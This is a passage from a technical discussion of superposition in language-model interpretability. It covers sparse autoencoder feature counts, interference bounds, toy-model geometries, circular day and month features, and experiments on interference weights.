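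However, the latents in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already be in superposition and that random layers preserve that superposition. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D maps it into fewer dimensions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same form. If so, the SAEs may be finding real structure in the random models, but that structure comes from the text and the embeddings, not from training.

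The usual defence is that these results discredit estimates of the features, not superposition itself. The synthetic experiment supports this, since the data were in superposition by construction, with 32 features per dimension, and most SAEs still failed. But if an SAE can miss real features and add latents for nonexistent ones, its latent count is not evidence that features outnumber dimensions. Hänni and colleagues likewise consider it unclear how much the success of SAEs supports the superposition hypothesis.

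### How many features can be active at once?

The number of active latents offers a different check, because interference grows with the number of features present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that about k² log d dimensions are enough for one fixed linear readout to recover all d features, to within a set error, for every possible combination of k active ones. The minimum number of dimensions is smaller by at most a factor of about log k. Non-linear readouts need only about k log(d/k) dimensions, by a classical result in compressed sensing.

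The k² comes from the worst case, in which the false signals from k active features all push the same readout in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Fitting d directions with overlaps that small takes about (k/ε)² log d dimensions.

In a typical case, some of the false signals are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Their sum then grows like √k instead of k, and the required width grows like k. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the directions are random, about k log d dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on any one set of k active features. This is consistent with the k² limit, because the worst-case theorem requires the readout to succeed on every possible set of k features, and there are so many sets that it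 will fail on some.

Reported SAEs fall between the two limits. The table leaves out constant factors, so only the rough sizes matter.

| SAE | Width m | Latents d | Active k | k² ln d | k ln d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Lawson and colleagues | 768 | 49,152 | 32 | 11,000 | 350 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 287,000 | 1,800 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | not published | 33.6 million | under 300 | under 1.6 million | under 5,200 |

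If the latents were the true features, no linear readout could come close to working for every combination of them. This is not a serious problem for a language model, because only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 32 features out of 49,152 occur in text.

The constants matter even in the typical case, which looks comfortable in the table. If the 32 active features in GPT-2 Small are a random selection, all equally strong, with random directions, the false signal at an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(32/768), or about 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, about 0.7% of the inactive features would appear to be present, giving about 350 false alarms alongside the 32 real features. Better directions would hardly help, because with so many features the mean squared overlap can't fall much below 1/768. Vompa's guarantee would require roughly 4,100 dimensions for the same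 threshold and a 1% chance of failure.

Yet this SAE, which Lawson and colleagues trained on all layers of GPT-2 Small together, explains about 91% of the variance with 32 active latents. There are several ways to reconcile the two. Real features may occur together in patterns that keep harmful interference low, a few features may be much stronger than the rest, or later layers may read the features non-linearly. Many latents may also not be independent features. The 91% figure can't show whether they are, because the encoder itself selects the 32 latents and there is no independent record of which features were present. The reconstruction also loses information that the model uses, since substituting it for the real activations raises the model's loss by 0.76.

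### Counting features directly

Calculating a packing degree for the residual stream requires a feature count that doesn't depend on dictionary size. One approach is to weight each latent i by its share pᵢ of the SAE's total activity. The effective number of latents is then exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy. A thousand equally active latents count as 1,000, while dead latents add nothing and rarely active ones add little.

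This removes the most arbitrary part of the count, but it still assumes that each latent stands for one feature. If ten latents represent one feature, the count goes up. SAEs are also most likely to miss rare features, which lowers the count, and these are the features that superposition can store with the least interference. In the two-dimensional example above, suppose that "only x₁", "only x₂" and "both" are equally common. Each of the three latents is active a third of the time, so the entropy count is 3, or 1.5 features per dimension, even though the space holds two features at right angles.

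## How overlapping features are arranged: toy-model shapes or groups of related features

Researchers can study the arrangement of feature directions without knowing how many features there are, and here the toy models make a definite prediction. If features are independent, equally important and equally rare, they settle into small regular shapes such as opposite (antipodal) pairs, triangles and pentagons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the shapes by the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

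Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. In an opposite pair, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and in a triangle each gets 2/3. In a pentagon, each feature is 72 degrees from two others and 144 degrees from the other two, with squared cosines of about 0.095 and 0.655. The sum is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension, which is an equal share of two dimensions among five features.

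Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of feature frequencies, because the ReLU removes the interference between the two features whenever only one is present.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each and found that the features' fractions of a dimension add up to approximately the number of dimensions. They proved that if the sum exactly equals the number of dimensions, the features divide into groups at right angles to one another, and each group spreads evenly over its own subspace. With p features of equal length in d dimensions, each gets d/p of a dimension.

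They checked the total only in toy models, and it would be a weak test of a large dictionary. For 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, the fractions add up to about 756, close to the maximum of 768, even though the directions form one huge group rather than pairs or pentagons.

### Opposite pairs in real models

Token embeddings would be an easy place to start on problem 4.25. Among 50,257 random directions in 768 dimensions, the most negative cosine would be around −0.23, so an opposite pair, with a cosine near −1, would stand out. The average squared cosines that Liu and colleagues measured can't reveal such pairs, because squaring removes the sign.

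Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In SAEs trained on the residual streams of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, these latents tended to form pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. The number of dense latents levelled off early in training, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that these latents reflect consistent structure in the residual stream.

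However, such a pair may represent a single signed quantity. Suppose the residual stream carries a number x, positive or negative, along a direction w. An ordinary SAE latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs one latent with activation ReLU(x) and direction w, and another with ReLU(−x) and direction −w. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best SAE for a single number, which has one latent if the number is usually zero and two opposite latents if it usually isn't. This would explain why dense latents are never active on more than half of the data. It also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative activations.

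The disappearance doesn't rule out two separate features, though. If the model stored "Tuesday rather than Wednesday" and "Python code" in opposite directions, as Nanda imagined, an SAE with signed latents could merge them too. The high frequency is better evidence for a signed quantity, because the features that share dimensions in toy models are rare. To find a pair like Nanda's, researchers would have to look for rare latents with opposite directions and unrelated meanings, and check that later layers use them separately.

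Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers have found circles and clusters of related features in real language models, rather than regular polytopes (the family of shapes that includes triangles and pentagons).

### Overlap that helps

In problem 4.26, Nanda asked whether features that often occur together get nearly separate directions. They should if overlap between them only causes errors, but Prieto and colleagues argue that it can also help. In the toy model, the readout of feature i is

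x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum is the interference. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have a positive dot product, the presence of "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". This is useful when both words are in the text, and if "Christmas" is absent, the negative bias and the ReLU can remove the false signal.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing d features separately requires squared weights that sum to about d, while projecting them onto the m directions in which they vary most requires a sum of only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

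Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve synthetic features with circular correlations, like those between months. How the ReLU network arranged these features depended on how many dimensions it had. With fewer than six, it arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

Prieto and colleagues then used real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, and the network had to compress this list and recover it. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. No two months were at right angles, but a linear readout still recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

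Other words in a sample often improved a word's readout. "Christmas" on its own produced a readout of 0.2 instead of the correct 1, but interference from other words brought the readout closer to 1 in 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas". "Beatles" was almost unreadable on its own, but its R² in real contexts was above 0.5.

Even so, the network relied on the ReLU to recover most of the words it recovered. In a network with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, 522 words were in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, or about 5.7 features per dimension in total. This is a clear case of bottleneck superposition with known features, but the network's only task was to store words.

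Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning, because the network had placed them near related words without storing much about them individually. So a cluster of related directions in a language model doesn't show that the model can recover each one.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in the residual stream of a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared, not to predict the next one. To answer problem 4.26, someone would have to take an ordinary language model and compare how often its features occur together against how much their directions overlap.

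### Is a circle one feature or twelve?

Circles occur in ordinary language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

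They treat such a circle as a single two-dimensional feature. By their definition, a feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. They scored each group by how closely it met this condition, since real activations rarely meet it exactly. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what random guessing among the seven days or twelve months would get, so it shows no sign of using its circles for this arithmetic.

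In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation at the starting day or month to a different point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for days. The plane from the SAE also worked in Mistral, with a somewhat smaller effect at layer 8 (an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations). The circle is therefore enough to steer the answer when the other information is missing, but the model may normally use other information as well.

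Prieto and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the months are twelve separate features that overlap because they occur in similar texts. But they accept that circles can also arise without such correlations, when a model needs a numerical value. They demonstrated this with a network trained to give the compass direction from one US city to another. It learned the cities' coordinates, although no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the coordinate subspace, and to 22% when they removed that subspace. Plotted in this subspace, the cities form a map that consists of two features rather than a thousand city features in superposition.

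For day arithmetic in Mistral, the evidence favours a single two-dimensional value over a separate yes/no feature for each day. Engels and colleagues tried points all over the plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which separate yes/no features would not explain. Either account could be right for GPT-2, where nobody has shown what the circles are for.

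Treating the months as twelve features in a plane gives six features per dimension, whereas treating them as one two-dimensional value means there is no superposition within the plane. A circular plot also doesn't show that the months occupy only a plane. In the word-storage network, they varied along a third component as well.

### Interference in trained models

If features overlap in the residual stream, the connections between them should be noisy. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this noise in a network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions. The matrix WᵀW contains the effective weight from each input feature to each output. Some of these weights reduce the loss, while others, called interference weights, exist only because feature directions overlap. In two training runs from different random starting points, the useful weights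 were positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

In a harder version, the network had to approximate a calculation on 128 features using 16 dimensions. Useful and interference weights had similar sizes, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues report that the weights from SAE latents to output tokens in *Towards Monosemanticity* look similar to their toy results. They call their note preliminary and its claims low-confidence. The comparison also doesn't isolate interference in the residual stream, because the language model's latents came from MLP activations and could interfere there before reaching the stream.

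In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested interference in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They chose pairs of SAE latents with overlapping directions but dissimilar descriptions. When they added one latent's direction to the activations, the model's predictions moved towards tokens associated with the other latent. The shift was larger for pairs with more overlap, but much smaller in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. Some of this effect follows from the geometry, because adding a vector that has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with another direction also adds a component along that direction. As with other SAE interventions, the effect doesn't establish that the latents are separate features of the model.

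They next looked for the same interference in larger models. They took text that activated interfering latents in both small models, put it before prompts for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and counted how often tokens of the target type entered the 30 most likely predictions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 28.2% for place names, compared with 24.5% with random text, and 48.2% for science words, compared with 42.2%. But the difference for science words in Gemma 2 9B was negligible (20.4% against 20.2%), and several other categories showed no clear transfer. For numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, text from latents with less overlap worked slightly better than text from latents with more overlap.

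If interference patterns recur across models, they can't be entirely random like the interference weights in the toy model. One explanation is that the overlapping features are related in ways their descriptions miss. For example, Gong and colleagues suggest that "Beethoven" might overlap with frustration because of the composer's deafness. They used two language models to look for such links in 459,229 shared pairs, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of them. In a separate test on 3,800 pairs, GPT-5-mini judged the overlapping pair more related than a matched pair with less overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

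The shared pairs had cosines above 0.4, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. Lack of space alone can't explain overlaps this large. They could come from related meanings, as Prieto and colleagues would expect, or from an SAE splitting one feature into several latents. The study covered SAEs from all the main parts of each layer, so it doesn't isolate the residual stream.

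In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) placed an SAE with 65,536 latents in the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B. They retrained the SAE with a penalty on overlap, then fine-tuned the language model around it. The penalty reduced overlap without a significant loss of accuracy on school maths problems. When they swapped the latent for one first name with the latent for another, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. So the model can work with less overlap than an SAE normally learns. But because they changed the model as well as the SAE, the result doesn't establish how the original model arranged its features.

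### Genres and simultaneous interference

The closest evidence on Nanda's genre idea (problem 4.27) comes from a toy model, not a language model. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were strongly negative. This fits the idea that features from different genres can overlap freely, but the network had no genre direction that later layers could use to distinguish the sets.

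A direction that marks genre could let code features and news features share dimensions. Let g be 1 for code and 0 for news, and let h, between 0 and 1, be the value of a code feature in code and of a news feature in news. Then ReLU(h + g − 1) equals h in code and 0 in news, while ReLU(h − g) equals h in news and 0 in code. With k shared dimensions and one for the genre, a model could store 2k features in k + 1 dimensions. Researchers could test for this by changing a real model's activations only along the genre direction and checking whether later layers use the shared dimensions differently.

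For problem 4.28, the closest result again comes from the word-storage network. "December" helps recover "Christmas" when both are present, while the contributions of all twelve months together almost cancel out. The network therefore handles several active features at once by using their correlations, which would not help with unrelated features.

In principle, a model can read two unrelated features from one dimension, even when both are present. If f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, the code h = f₁ + 2f₂ gives a different value for each of the four combinations. A later layer can recover f₂ as ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2), and then f₁ as h − 2f₂. The standard toy models can't use this code because each output has only one ReLU, and recovering f₁ requires an output that rises, falls and rises again as h increases. A transformer's MLP layer could use it, although interference from other features would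 easily blur the four values. None of these experiments looked for or found such a code in a language model.
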